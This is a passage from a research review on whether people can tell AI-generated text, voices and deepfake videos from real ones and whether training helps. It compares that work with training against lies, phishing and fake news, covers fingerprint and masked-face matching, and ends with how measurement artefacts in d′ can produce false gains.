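Earlier research had found smaller or less consistent gains. Clark and colleagues (2021) tested three kinds of brief instruction, and according to Milička and colleagues, only the one that used annotated examples had a significant effect. Dugan and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the sentence where a text switched from human to machine writing. Skill varied widely, and some people improved over time when they had an incentive. That task doesn't produce the usual hits and false alarms, so its scores are hard to compare with d′ from other studies.

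### People who often write with language models

The best human detectors of AI text in these studies had no training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to judge English magazine and newspaper articles one at a time. Five often used language models for writing or editing, and the other four used them only for other purposes or not at all.

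On the same 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o, the four participants without writing experience caught 57% of the AI articles but also labelled about 52% of the human ones as AI (d′ of about 0.1, c of −0.1). The five frequent users caught 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled only 3% of the human ones (d′ of about 3.3, c of 0.2), so their advantage was almost entirely in discrimination.

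The four inexperienced readers are probably typical. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants rated whether news articles came from a person or from one of six language models. Their average ratings of human and AI articles differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could be chance.

The five frequent users then judged four more batches, including articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by o1-Pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. In one batch, the researchers paraphrased the AI articles. In another, they told o1-Pro to avoid the signs the readers said they looked for. The table covers all 300 articles, half of them AI-generated.

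| Frequent user | AI articles called AI | Human articles called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 7% | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 59% | 2% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 97% | 6% | 3.5 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 93% | 1% | 3.7 | 0.4 |

The five readers' majority vote was wrong about only one article, an AI text that most of them judged to be human. Voting worked well because the readers relied on different clues, so they rarely made the same mistake.

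The comparison doesn't prove that using language models causes the skill. After one frequent user did almost perfectly in a first trial, the researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who all did well. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but people who edit text for a living may read more closely. Milička and colleagues found no relation between how often people used language models and how well they did, with or without feedback. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people who used chatbots more often had a higher d′ in only one of two tasks.

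These results may be compatible. The Czech participants reported how often they used language models for any purpose, while Russell and colleagues' experts used them specifically to write and edit. The Czech passages were also only about 100 words long, and a whole article contains more clues, such as quotations that all sound alike or a vague, optimistic ending.

### What experience teaches

In their written explanations, inexperienced readers took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew the particular words that language models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". Inexperienced readers also thought correct grammar suggested a human author, although human writers make more errors than language models. They attributed neutral prose to AI, which caused many false alarms because newspaper articles are often neutral.

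Short lessons usually teach a list of signs. Someone who edits AI drafts every day also learns how often each sign occurs and what AI text looks like without it. If they also read a lot of human writing, they know how often people use the same words.

One of Russell and colleagues' tests suggests that a list of clues can't replace this experience. They compiled the experts' clues into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o, which then judged the same 300 articles. The guidebook raised the model's hits from 71% to 76% and its false alarms from 6.7% to 8.7%. Its d′ stayed at about 2.07, while c fell from 0.47 to 0.33. When the model also reasoned before answering, the guidebook raised hits from 42% to 78%. Most of that increase again came from response bias, since c fell from 1.13 to 0.24 while d′ rose only from 1.85 to 2.02. The guidebook might help a human learner more than it helped GPT-4o, but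 nobody has tried this.

Experience can also become outdated. On the first three batches, the third expert caught 93% of AI articles and mistook 2% of human ones for AI, for a d′ of about 3.5. On the two o1-Pro batches, the same expert caught only 5 of 60 AI articles, and d′ fell to about 0.7. The expert had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both.

This expert's response bias, c, rose from about 0.3 to 1.8, but only because the new AI articles seemed much more human. The false-alarm rate hardly changed, so the expert required about as much evidence as before to call an article AI-written.

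The first expert instead became more likely to mislabel human articles as AI-written, doing so for 3 of 120 in the first four batches but 7 of 30 in the last, where the o1-Pro articles avoided the usual signs of AI text. The human articles came from the same kinds of publication throughout, so the increase looks like added suspicion. The numbers are small, but they suggest that even experts may start to mislabel human writing when they know that AI text has become harder to recognise.

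### False accusations in schools

In a school, a false alarm can mean accusing an honest student. At the error rates in Russell and colleagues' study, the inexperienced readers would suspect about 16 of 30 honest essays, while the frequent users would suspect one.

Teachers may not do much better than other people. Milička and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Fleckenstein and colleagues in which new and experienced teachers judged essays written by AI or by learners of English. Both groups were overconfident, and the new teachers generally could not tell the two kinds of essay apart. The experienced teachers did slightly better on good essays but failed on weak ones, perhaps because they didn't realise that AI can produce poor writing.

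Accusations in real schools are harder to interpret. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers reported this. The survey doesn't measure a false-alarm rate, because it counts students rather than honest essays and relies on self-reports.

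It also doesn't measure teachers' own judgment, since many accusations begin with detection software. In *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), one student on Reddit describes a teacher who asked ChatGPT whether it had written an essay and believed the answer. To find out whether training reduces false accusations, researchers would need to test teachers on essays of known authorship before and after a course, and report results separately for the essays students wrote themselves.

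### A short course on synthetic voices

Training on voices has produced a small gain in discrimination and a large shift in response bias. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 native Mandarin speakers on sentences spoken by three people and by AI clones of their voices. Each participant judged 297 sentences, listened to about 12 minutes of stories labelled as human or AI, and then judged 297 recordings of new sentences.

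Average d′ rose from 0.38 to 0.54, with the largest increase for the lower-quality clones (0.51 to 0.76) and the smallest for the better ones (0.27 to 0.34). The overall effect of training narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), and the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the average gain from just below 0 to about 0.31. The data are therefore compatible both with no benefit and with a gain as large as those from many flaw lessons on faces, so they don't establish the claim in the paper's title that training "does not improve" discrimination.

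The shift in bias was much clearer. After training, listeners answered "AI" far more readily (p < 0.001). The paper reports this as a rise in c for all three detection targets, human speech and the two kinds of AI speech. By the usual formula, more "AI" answers should raise c when the target is human speech and lower it when the target is AI speech, so Yang and colleagues probably scored all three in the same direction. For human speech, the shift in c was almost three times as large as the gain in d′, relative to how much individuals varied.

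The course may have caused this shift, because six of its nine stories used AI voices. Listeners could have learned that AI voices were common without learning how they sounded. Two thirds of the test sentences were also AI-generated, so answering "AI" more often would have raised accuracy.

### Other attempts to train listeners

Training with fewer examples has also had little effect on listeners. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested 529 people in English or Mandarin and had half of them listen to five labelled deepfakes first. Among people who judged single clips, the area under the ROC curve was 0.738 without the examples and 0.755 with them, which corresponds to a rise in d′ of only about 0.08.

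The examples also raised scores by almost 4 points on a measure that combined accuracy with confidence (p = 0.001). The gain was about the same when people chose between two clips, so it didn't come only from people becoming more suspicious. But people could also score higher on this measure by being more confident in answers they would have got right anyway.

Listeners did much better with pairs than with single clips, choosing the fake 85.6% of the time. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1.50, compared with 1.07 for single clips, although the two should match in theory. Pairs probably helped because both clips contained the same sentence, so differences between sentences couldn't hide the signs of AI. A person who answers a suspicious phone call rarely has a real recording of the same sentence to compare it with.

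Practice with feedback may help. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game that revealed the answer after each clip. Players got 67% right in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds got 71%. Scores levelled off after about 20 rounds.

These learning results include only accuracy, so they can't fully settle whether discrimination improved. But about half the clips were real, and players overall leaned only slightly towards answering "fake". A shift in bias alone could have raised accuracy from 67% to 71% only if new players had started with a strong bias towards "real" or "fake" (a c of about ±0.7). Better discrimination is a more likely explanation, but many people stopped playing early, and those who continued may have been better from the start.

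An untrained comparison group can also improve. Bhalli, Naqvi and colleagues (*Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features*, 2024) trained undergraduates to listen for features of speech that had helped software detect fakes. In *Sociolinguistically informed educational trainings for audio deepfake discernment* (2024), a presentation from the same university, the control group improved by 4% after a short reading about audio deepfakes, mostly because it did better on real clips. Without that group, a similar improvement after the full course could have been mistaken for an effect of learning to hear the features.

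### Do listeners now distrust real voices?

Müller and Choong also compared their results with those of a similar game from 2021. People caught almost the same share of fake voices as before but accepted fewer real ones. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at detecting synthetic speech and have become more sceptical. The table adds d′ and c, and includes the single-clip results from Mai and colleagues for comparison.

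| Study | Fake voices called fake | Real voices called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 game | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Mai and colleagues | 73.0% | 32.2% | 1.07 | −0.08 |
| Müller and Choong | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 | −0.10 |

Discrimination fell by about 0.29 between the two games, which means newer voices are harder to tell from real ones. The criterion c fell by 0.10, which means people have also become somewhat more suspicious. On the z scale, the loss of discrimination accounts for about three fifths of the rise in false alarms, and the added suspicion accounts for the rest. The two changes had opposite effects on hits and nearly cancelled out, so people seemed to detect fakes as well as before.

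Even this comparison is uncertain, because the two games used different recordings and attracted different players. For example, if the real clips in the later game had poorer sound, they might have seemed more artificial without any change in the listeners.

### When the brain responds differently but the listener cannot tell

Yang and colleagues used scalp electrodes to measure how closely their listeners' brain activity followed the rise and fall of loudness in each sentence. Before training, they found no reliable difference between the responses to human speech and to the two qualities of AI speech. After training, the responses differed at about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues conclude that the auditory system had quickly adapted to differences that listeners could not yet use in their judgments.

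That would be encouraging, since a better course might teach people to use what their brains already register, but the evidence is limited. The researchers tested the two sessions separately and found a reliable difference in only one, which doesn't establish that training changed the response. The study also had no untrained group, so any change could have come from hearing hundreds of sentences during the first test.

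Average brain responses can also differ even when the response to a single sentence reveals little about the type of speech. The averages covered 30 people and many sentences, but a listener has to judge each sentence after hearing it once. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the type of speech from patterns across the electrodes, and it performed at chance. Other measures might do better, but this result doesn't suggest that listeners were missing a strong signal.

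*Human brains implicitly and rapidly distinguish AI from human voices* also reports a fast difference in brain responses to AI and human voices. With videos, however, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, found no reliable difference in brain activity or eye movements between people watching real videos and people watching deepfakes, both without sound. Viewers still judged about 80% of the videos correctly.

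Arisoy and colleagues argue that if the brain doesn't respond differently to a deepfake, no training or device can bring out a hidden response. But the viewers in their study could tell most of the videos apart, so the viewers' brains must have registered some difference that the equipment missed. The equipment wasn't simply faulty, since it detected a difference when people watched celebrity look-alikes, but it recorded from few electrodes and mainly tracked general states such as attention.

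Scalp recordings are a poor guide to how much training could achieve, because they can detect differences that listeners don't use and miss differences that viewers do. A direct test would be to train people for longer and see whether d′ rises on new voices.

### Advice and feedback on deepfake videos

Written advice has not helped people spot deepfake videos. Somoray and Miller (2023) had 454 people judge ten real videos and ten deepfakes, after giving some of them a list of visual signs to look for. The list did not change their accuracy, which averaged about 61%, or their confidence. Discrimination could still have improved, but only if a shift in response bias had cancelled out the gain in accuracy almost exactly.

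Viewers may need several kinds of information to spot a deepfake. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) asked 195 people which cues they had used to judge real and deepfake videos. Participants were more accurate on real videos than on deepfakes, which means they leaned towards answering "real". When they were right, they had often combined what they saw and heard with intuition. A list of visual flaws covers only part of what they used, but Chen and Goh did not test a course based on their findings.

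Exceptional face recognition doesn't seem to help people spot deepfake videos either. Ramon, Vowels and Groh (2024) tested super-recognisers, Berlin police officers and members of the public on videos from 2020 or earlier, many with swapped faces. In one task people chose the deepfake from a pair, and in the other they judged one video at a time. Super-recognisers had no reliable advantage in either task. Among the officers, skill at recognising faces was almost unrelated to success at detecting deepfakes.

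The officers chose the deepfake in about 80% of pairs, a d′ of about 1.2, so the test wasn't too hard to reveal differences. Ramon and colleagues suggest that movement gave everyone useful information and reduced the advantage that super-recognisers have with still faces. The study did not train anyone, and for single videos it reports only overall accuracy, which can't show whether the groups differed in response bias.

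The largest recent test of feedback on videos has a more basic problem, which is that it retested people on the same videos they had been given the answers to. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 videos and told them the correct answer after each one before retesting them. They did this with two collections of videos, and accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other. People missed fewer fakes, while false alarms stayed the same.

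If people began with no bias toward answering "real" or "fake", d′ rose by about 0.26 on the first collection and 0.49 on the second. But they had already learned the correct answer for every video. They would have improved just as much if they had remembered the answers for one video in eight on the first collection, or one in five on the second, and judged the rest no better than before.

Memory alone should also have reduced false alarms, because people had learned which videos were real. Perhaps they remembered the fakes better, or became more suspicious of the videos they had forgotten. Hashmi and colleagues' results can't separate these explanations from learning to detect fakes. A second test with new videos could, especially if it included a group that had practised without feedback.

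## What did training against lies, phishing and fake news change?

Training against lies, phishing and fake news has often made people more suspicious, but only some of it has clearly improved discrimination. Researchers in these fields began separating the two effects years before AI fakes became common. Here, a hit means recognising a lie, scam or false story, and a false alarm means rejecting an honest statement, genuine message or true story.

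### Lie detection

Reviews by Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly classify about 54% of statements as lies or truths, and tend to believe what they hear. Training that only made people more suspicious would help them catch more lies but also lead them to disbelieve more honest people.

Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *"He's Guilty!"*, pooled the few studies that had compared police investigators or trained students with untrained people. The investigators and trained students called more statements deceptive but were no better at telling lies from truths. Meissner and Kassin also showed police investigators taped interviews about mock crimes. Those with more training and experience were more likely to answer "deceit" but, again, were no better at telling lies from truths.

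A later meta-analysis, *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016), was more encouraging. It combined 30 studies with control groups and found that training raised overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the eleven studies that allowed separate estimates, accuracy rose by 0.42 standard deviations on lies and by 0.06 on truths, though the rise on truths could be chance. Catching more lies without disbelieving more truths raises d′, so training probably did more, on average, than make people suspicious.

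Lessons in spotting lies worked better when they covered what people say rather than body language or tone of voice. When a lesson taught signs of honesty instead of signs of lying, accuracy rose only on true statements. This fits the results of cue retraining for AI faces, which gives people reasons to answer "real" as well as "AI". But there may be little to teach, because DePaulo and colleagues' 2003 review found that most possible signs of lying had only a weak link to it or none.

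### Phishing

Phishing messages and websites imitate real organisations to steal passwords or money. *Teaching Johnny Not to Fall for Phish* (Kumaraguru, Sheng and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which people judged websites before and after 15 minutes of training. One group read existing online advice. Another played Anti-Phishing Phil, a game in which a fish eats worms carrying genuine web addresses and rejects those carrying fraudulent ones.

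The online advice mainly made people more cautious, while the game raised d′. Each group had only 14 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the game taught players to check the web address, which is an unusually good cue because a criminal can copy the appearance of a bank's website exactly but normally can't use the bank's own address. Players also practised on both genuine and fraudulent addresses and learned whether they were right.

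Training at work has produced much smaller benefits. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a San Diego hospital system over eight months. Some employees saw a lesson whenever they fell for an email, and their failure rate was less than two percentage points lower than that of employees who received no lessons. Most people spent a minute or less on the lesson page, so the benefit may have been small mainly because they read so little of it.

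The trial counted only failures on phishing emails, so its results can't be used to distinguish discrimination from caution. An employee who ignored every unexpected email would have passed all ten tests but missed genuine messages.

### Games against fake news

The most detailed dispute is about "inoculation" games, which expose players to weakened examples of misinformation to try to help them resist real examples. In Bad News, which takes about 15 minutes, players run a fake news site and gain followers by using six techniques, such as emotional language, conspiracy theories and impersonation. Go Viral! takes about five minutes and covers three techniques used in COVID-19 misinformation.

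The games' developers asked people to rate news items from 1 to 7 for reliability or manipulativeness before and after playing. Players trusted false items less afterwards, and the developers concluded that the games helped people spot misinformation. But some of these studies left true items out of the main analysis. For example, Basol and colleagues (2020) showed people 18 false items and three true ones but reported results only for the false ones.

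Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, re-analysed five papers with 17,867 participants. They built a ROC curve from each person's ratings and used the area under it to measure discrimination. They also calculated an index of response bias at each cut-off on the rating scale and averaged the results:

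B″ = [(1 − T)(1 − U) − TU] / [(1 − T)(1 − U) + TU]

T is the share of true items a person accepts as true, and U is the share of false items they accept as true. The index runs from −1 to 1, and positive values indicate a lean towards answering "false". Suppose someone accepts 80% of true items and 40% of false ones before a game, then 60% and 20% afterwards. The index rises from −0.45 to 0.45, but d′ stays at about 1.1.

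Four of the experiments compared a training game with Tetris, which teaches nothing about news. Basol and colleagues (2020) and Maertens and colleagues (2021) tested Bad News, and Basol and colleagues (2021) tested Go Viral!. The table shows how much each measure changed. Where people took several later tests, the change is based on the average of those tests.

| Experiment | Area under curve, news game | Area under curve, Tetris | Bias index, news game | Bias index, Tetris |
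|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basol and colleagues (2020) | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), first | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.30 | +0.07 |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), second | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Basol and colleagues (2021) | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.03 |

The news games made people more suspicious but had at best a small effect on discrimination. Across all the experiments in the re-analysis, the bias index rose by 0.57 standard deviations after a news game and by 0.16 in control groups, a reliable difference (p = 0.012). The area under the curve, which measures discrimination, rose by 0.17 standard deviations after a news game and by 0.09 in control groups, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.61).

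These figures are compatible with a modest improvement in discrimination from the games, because the published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations for the difference between games and controls.

In one study of 13,564 players (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019), discrimination did improve after Bad News, with the area under the curve rising from 0.88 to 0.91. But the two true items were major news stories, about Brexit and Donald Trump's plan for a border wall, while the researchers had invented the false ones. Players already knew the true stories well, so even a general rise in suspicion would have lowered their trust mainly in the false items. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham therefore attribute the gain to the choice of items.

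Even with better-matched items, trust can fall more for false news than for true news without any improvement in discrimination. A stricter criterion alone could cut acceptance of false items from 50% to 36% and of true items only from 95% to 90%.

### Why the games might raise suspicion

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham give two explanations for the greater suspicion. Players may see the same evidence as before but demand more of it before they trust a story. Or they may now see signs of manipulation in both true and false stories. Both explanations would produce the same ratings, so the ROC analysis can't distinguish them.

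The second explanation is plausible because real news, even in respectable newspapers, often uses techniques that the games teach people to distrust, such as emotional headlines and polarised coverage. A player may correctly spot emotional language in a true story and still reject the story, just as someone trained on AI flaws may reject a real photograph because of an odd earring.

The mix of test items may also have contributed. Most of the studies of Bad News used far more false items than true ones, so people could have learned during the test that "false" was usually the right answer. This can't explain the results for Go Viral!, where the tests used equal numbers of true and false items.

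Four student teams at the University of Victoria ran their own experiments on the Bad News game with 353 people, using eight true and 24 false tweets (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023, *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*). Players' belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations, and their belief in true tweets fell by 0.51. The area under the ROC curve did not improve, and the data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on this measure than if it had one. This is stronger evidence against a substantial gain than a non-significant result alone.

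### What happened when researchers added feedback?

Researchers who had worked on the games accepted that players might become too sceptical of true news, and tried to correct this with feedback. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024), some players finished the game by judging several true and false items and learning whether they were right. If players of Harmony Square, a similar game about political disinformation, wrongly called a true headline misleading, they read that "sometimes a headline is just a headline".

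The next table shows how players' average ratings changed on the seven-point reliability scale.

| Game | False items | True items | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Square | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| Harmony Square with feedback | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| Bad News | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| Bad News with feedback | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |

Harmony Square players who received feedback separated true and false items much better than those who did not, mainly because they trusted true news more. Measuring only belief in false news would have missed this and made feedback seem to halve the game's benefit.

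The ROC results also favour feedback. The area under the curve improved by 0.39 standard deviations for Harmony Square and 0.06 for Bad News, and both gains were statistically reliable. In two further tests of Bad News with feedback, one gain was reliable and the other could have been chance. The researchers collected data with and without feedback in different periods instead of assigning players at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

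Two randomised experiments avoid this problem. In the first, 191 people played Bad News, and half then received feedback on a separate set of items. A week later, the feedback group's trust in false items had fallen by 0.56 standard deviations more than the other group's, and its trust in true items had risen by 1.03 standard deviations more. A general increase in suspicion would have lowered trust in both.

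However, feedback in this experiment rewarded only ratings near the ends of the scale, so people may have learned to give more extreme answers. That would widen the gap between the average ratings of true and false items even if people ranked the items no better. The second experiment, with just over 300 people, included a group that was told only whether each rating fell on the correct side of the midpoint. This group's trust in false items fell by 0.35 standard deviations more than the control group's, and its trust in true items rose by 0.47 more. This supports a real benefit from feedback. But everyone had played the game, so neither experiment shows whether feedback would have worked as well without the game.

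Practice with feedback doesn't always help people tell true news from false. Modirrousta-Galian (2023) randomly assigned 282 people to practise on true and false items with feedback (with or without game elements), play Bad News, or receive no training. The groups did not differ reliably in discrimination afterwards. DISCERN-AI, the cue retraining course for AI faces, was developed from this fake news research but adds explicit advice on which cues to use.

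### Is the dispute over the games settled?

The newest study, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation games and videos both consistently improved discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier re-analysis and quotes the researchers' conclusion that inoculation worked "without inducing response bias". One of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, helped develop Bad News, but the method does separate discrimination from bias.

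The two analyses conflict less on discrimination than their conclusions suggest. In all four experiments that compared the news game with Tetris, the area under the curve rose 0.01 to 0.03 more after the news game. A real average benefit could easily have been too small for the first re-analysis to detect. The larger analysis also includes videos, which may work differently from games.

The claim about response bias is harder to reconcile with the experiments on Bad News. People who played it became more suspicious than people who played Tetris in every published comparison in the table, and again in the Victoria experiments. An average near zero could hide this effect if other interventions made people less suspicious. The review *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* cites the newer analysis but still describes researchers as disagreeing about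 whether these games improve discrimination or risk making people sceptical of all news.

### Matching fingerprints and masked faces

Short lessons have improved discrimination more clearly when people judge whether two fingerprints or two photographs come from the same person. Although people see both images together, response bias can still affect their answers, because they could call every pair "same" or every pair "different". A hit here is a matching pair called "same", and a positive c means a bias towards "different".

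In *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners*, Growns, Towler and colleagues (2022) taught people to look for rare details in fingerprints. Rare details help because prints from two different people are unlikely to share them. If a share *p* of people have a certain detail, and we ignore smudges and other recording errors, two prints from the same finger will both show it with probability *p*, while prints from two different people will both show it with probability *p*². A shared detail is therefore 1/*p* times as likely if the prints match. If half of people have the detail, sharing it only doubles the odds of a match, but if one person in 100 has it, sharing it multiplies the odds by 100.

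In *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022) taught novices to compare ears and marks such as moles and scars, then tested the training on pairs of photographs in which one face wore a mask. The cues came from earlier research in which professional face examiners rated how similar 11 features looked in pairs of photographs. The examiners' ratings of ears and marks best predicted whether the photographs showed the same person, but novices gave these features too little weight.

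Most of the control groups in the following table took a lesson about resolving conflicts. The third fingerprint experiment had no untrained group.

| Experiment | People trained | d′ before | d′ after | Control d′ before | Control d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked faces | Novices | 1.32 | 1.56 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| Fingerprints, first | Novices | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Fingerprints, second | Novices | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
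| Fingerprints, third | Examiners | 3.03 | 3.30 | – | – |
| Fingerprints, third | Novices | 0.69 | 0.60 | – | – |

The second fingerprint experiment gives the clearest evidence. It tested 348 people, the groups started at almost the same level, and training didn't reliably change response bias. The first experiment is weaker because the trained group was already better before the lesson and the control group got worse. The trained group also became more inclined to answer "different".

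In the third experiment, professional examiners improved after the fingerprint lesson, even though they had 13 years of experience on average. Practice probably doesn't explain this, because they didn't improve reliably after a similar lesson about faces. Novices didn't benefit from the fingerprint lesson this time, so it doesn't reliably help beginners.

In the experiment on masked faces, the median lesson took about 100 seconds. The trained group's d′ improved significantly more than the control group's (p = 0.006), but the difference in the area under the curve, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main measure, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.078). Response bias moved towards "same" by similar amounts in both groups. Without the control group, the researchers might have attributed that shift to the lesson, but it probably came from doing a long task.

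The gains in d′ of about 0.2 to 0.3 are similar to those from flaw training on AI faces. Lessons about fingerprints and masked faces didn't dramatically improve people's performance, but the gains didn't depend on people becoming more suspicious.

### What makes a lesson work?

The most important condition for successful training seems to be a cue that really separates the two kinds of item. Growns and colleagues give an example from sorting newly hatched chicks by sex, which takes professionals years to master. Researchers interviewed experts and identified one useful difference in the shape of the genitals. After a minute of instruction on this difference, novices' performance rose by almost 40%.

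Directing people's attention to details helps only if they are the right details. The first fingerprint experiment also taught people to use rare facial features, such as crooked noses, dimples and scars, but their face matching didn't improve. After the researchers added one slide telling people to look at ears and facial marks, both face and fingerprint matching improved in a pilot test. Carragher and colleagues could not replicate an earlier finding that telling people to look at the eyebrows helped.

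Seeing both genuine and fake examples can help people learn how often a cue misleads them. This may explain part of the difference between the phishing game, which included genuine addresses, and Bad News, in which players mostly practise creating false stories. It also fits the rise in false alarms after lessons that showed only AI faces. But balanced examples may matter less when the cue is strong. The lesson on masked faces mainly showed how similar ears and marks could indicate a match, yet it raised d′ without shifting bias more than the control lesson did.

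Training can work without feedback, and feedback alone is not always enough. The lessons on ears and on rare fingerprint details worked mainly by telling people what to compare. In earlier face-matching studies, feedback on each answer helped only the people who had done worst, and only slightly. A person who learns that an answer was wrong still has to work out why, and may settle on a useless cue. Feedback did help people who had played the inoculation games, perhaps because they had learned to notice manipulation techniques but not how often true stories use them too.

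## Could the method of measurement produce a false gain in discrimination?

The usual formula for d′ can show a gain when people have only become more suspicious, because it assumes that impressions of AI-made and real items vary equally. Most of the gains in d′ in the training experiments are below 0.5, so a modest error would matter. Scoring rules, averaging and study design can also produce false gains.

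### When AI items vary less than real ones

Suppose a viewer gets an impression of how artificial each face looks. For real faces, these impressions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For AI faces, they have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.75. The viewer says "AI" whenever the impression exceeds 1. A lesson then makes the viewer more suspicious, which lowers the cut-off to 0 but doesn't change how the faces look. The table shows the effect on d′, both in this case and when impressions of AI faces vary as much as those of real faces or more.

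| Spread of AI faces | Cut-off | H | F | Computed d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 50% | 16% | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 91% | 50% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 50% | 16% | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 79% | 50% | 0.80 |

With a spread of 0.75, added suspicion looks like a one-third gain in discrimination. With a spread of 1.25, it looks like a loss and could hide a real gain of the same size.

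The error arises because z(H) counts distance in standard deviations of the AI curve, while z(F) counts it in standard deviations of the real curve. Lowering the cut-off by 1 raises z(F) by 1 but raises z(H) by 1/0.75, or 1.33. If *s* is the spread of AI items relative to real ones, then:

false change in d′ = (1/s − 1) × (change in z(F))

The error is therefore zero if false alarms stay the same, and large only if they change a lot. The next table applies the formula to several training experiments, assuming AI items had a spread of 0.75.

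| Training | Measured gain in d′ | Part that could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Bray and colleagues, advice and reminders | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Rehman and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| McGuire and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary viewers | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | 0.71 | −0.01 |
| Kamali and colleagues | 0.36 | −0.02 |

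Under this assumption, most of the gain in Rehman and colleagues' study could be false, as could all of the small gain in McGuire and colleagues' study. The gain in Bray and colleagues' study would shrink by more than a quarter. The gains in the other studies would shrink by at most about a tenth, because their false alarms rose only slightly or fell.

### How often the error misleads researchers

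In memory research, this error is common enough to produce false discoveries. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, analysed results from 960 people who each memorised two lists of words. After each list, people judged 126 words, half from the list ("old") and half new. The researchers told them to expect about 30% old words in one test and 70% in the other. People answered "old" 41% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, but their ROC curves overlapped, so their memory was equally good in both.

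The researchers then repeatedly split these people at random into "experiments" of different sizes and checked how often each measure showed a significant difference in memory. A valid measure should show one about 5% of the time.

| People per experiment | d′ | Hits minus false alarms | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12.8% | 14.3% | 4.7% |
| 48 | 23.7% | 27.0% | 6.1% |
| 96 | 45.4% | 51.8% | 8.9% |
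| 192 | 79.0% | 85.5% | 14.6% |

The measure in the last column, d_a, allows the two curves to have different widths. The other measures got worse with more people because a larger sample reduces random error but not systematic error. Repeating a study that uses them would therefore reproduce the mistake. In simulations, Levi and colleagues found that the rate of false results could reach 100% with enough people and trials.

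These rates don't carry over directly to AI fakes. In memory tests, old words typically vary about 25% more in memory strength than new ones, and d′ produced false differences at only the expected 5% rate when the simulated curves were equally wide. The risk of a false gain in training studies therefore depends on how much the spread of people's impressions differs between AI and real items.

### Do AI faces vary less than real ones?

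Impressions of AI faces might vary less than impressions of real faces if AI faces cluster near an average face while real ones include more unusual faces. In one theory of face perception, people represent each face by how far it lies from that average. Gray and colleagues explain that real faces are already most common near the average, and that the way StyleGAN learns reinforces this pattern.

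Their images fit this idea in some respects. The AI faces varied about a third less than the real ones in colour saturation and brightness, and about a tenth less in contrast. But variation in pixels isn't the same as variation in how artificial a face looks, and the researchers found little evidence that people used saturation to judge the faces.

However, faces from at least some generators may not cluster near the average. Ivory and colleagues found that people rated faces from Adobe Firefly as more distinctive than real ones, and Sulimani and colleagues found that people recognised AI faces better than real ones in a memory test. Neither result measures the spread of impressions, though.

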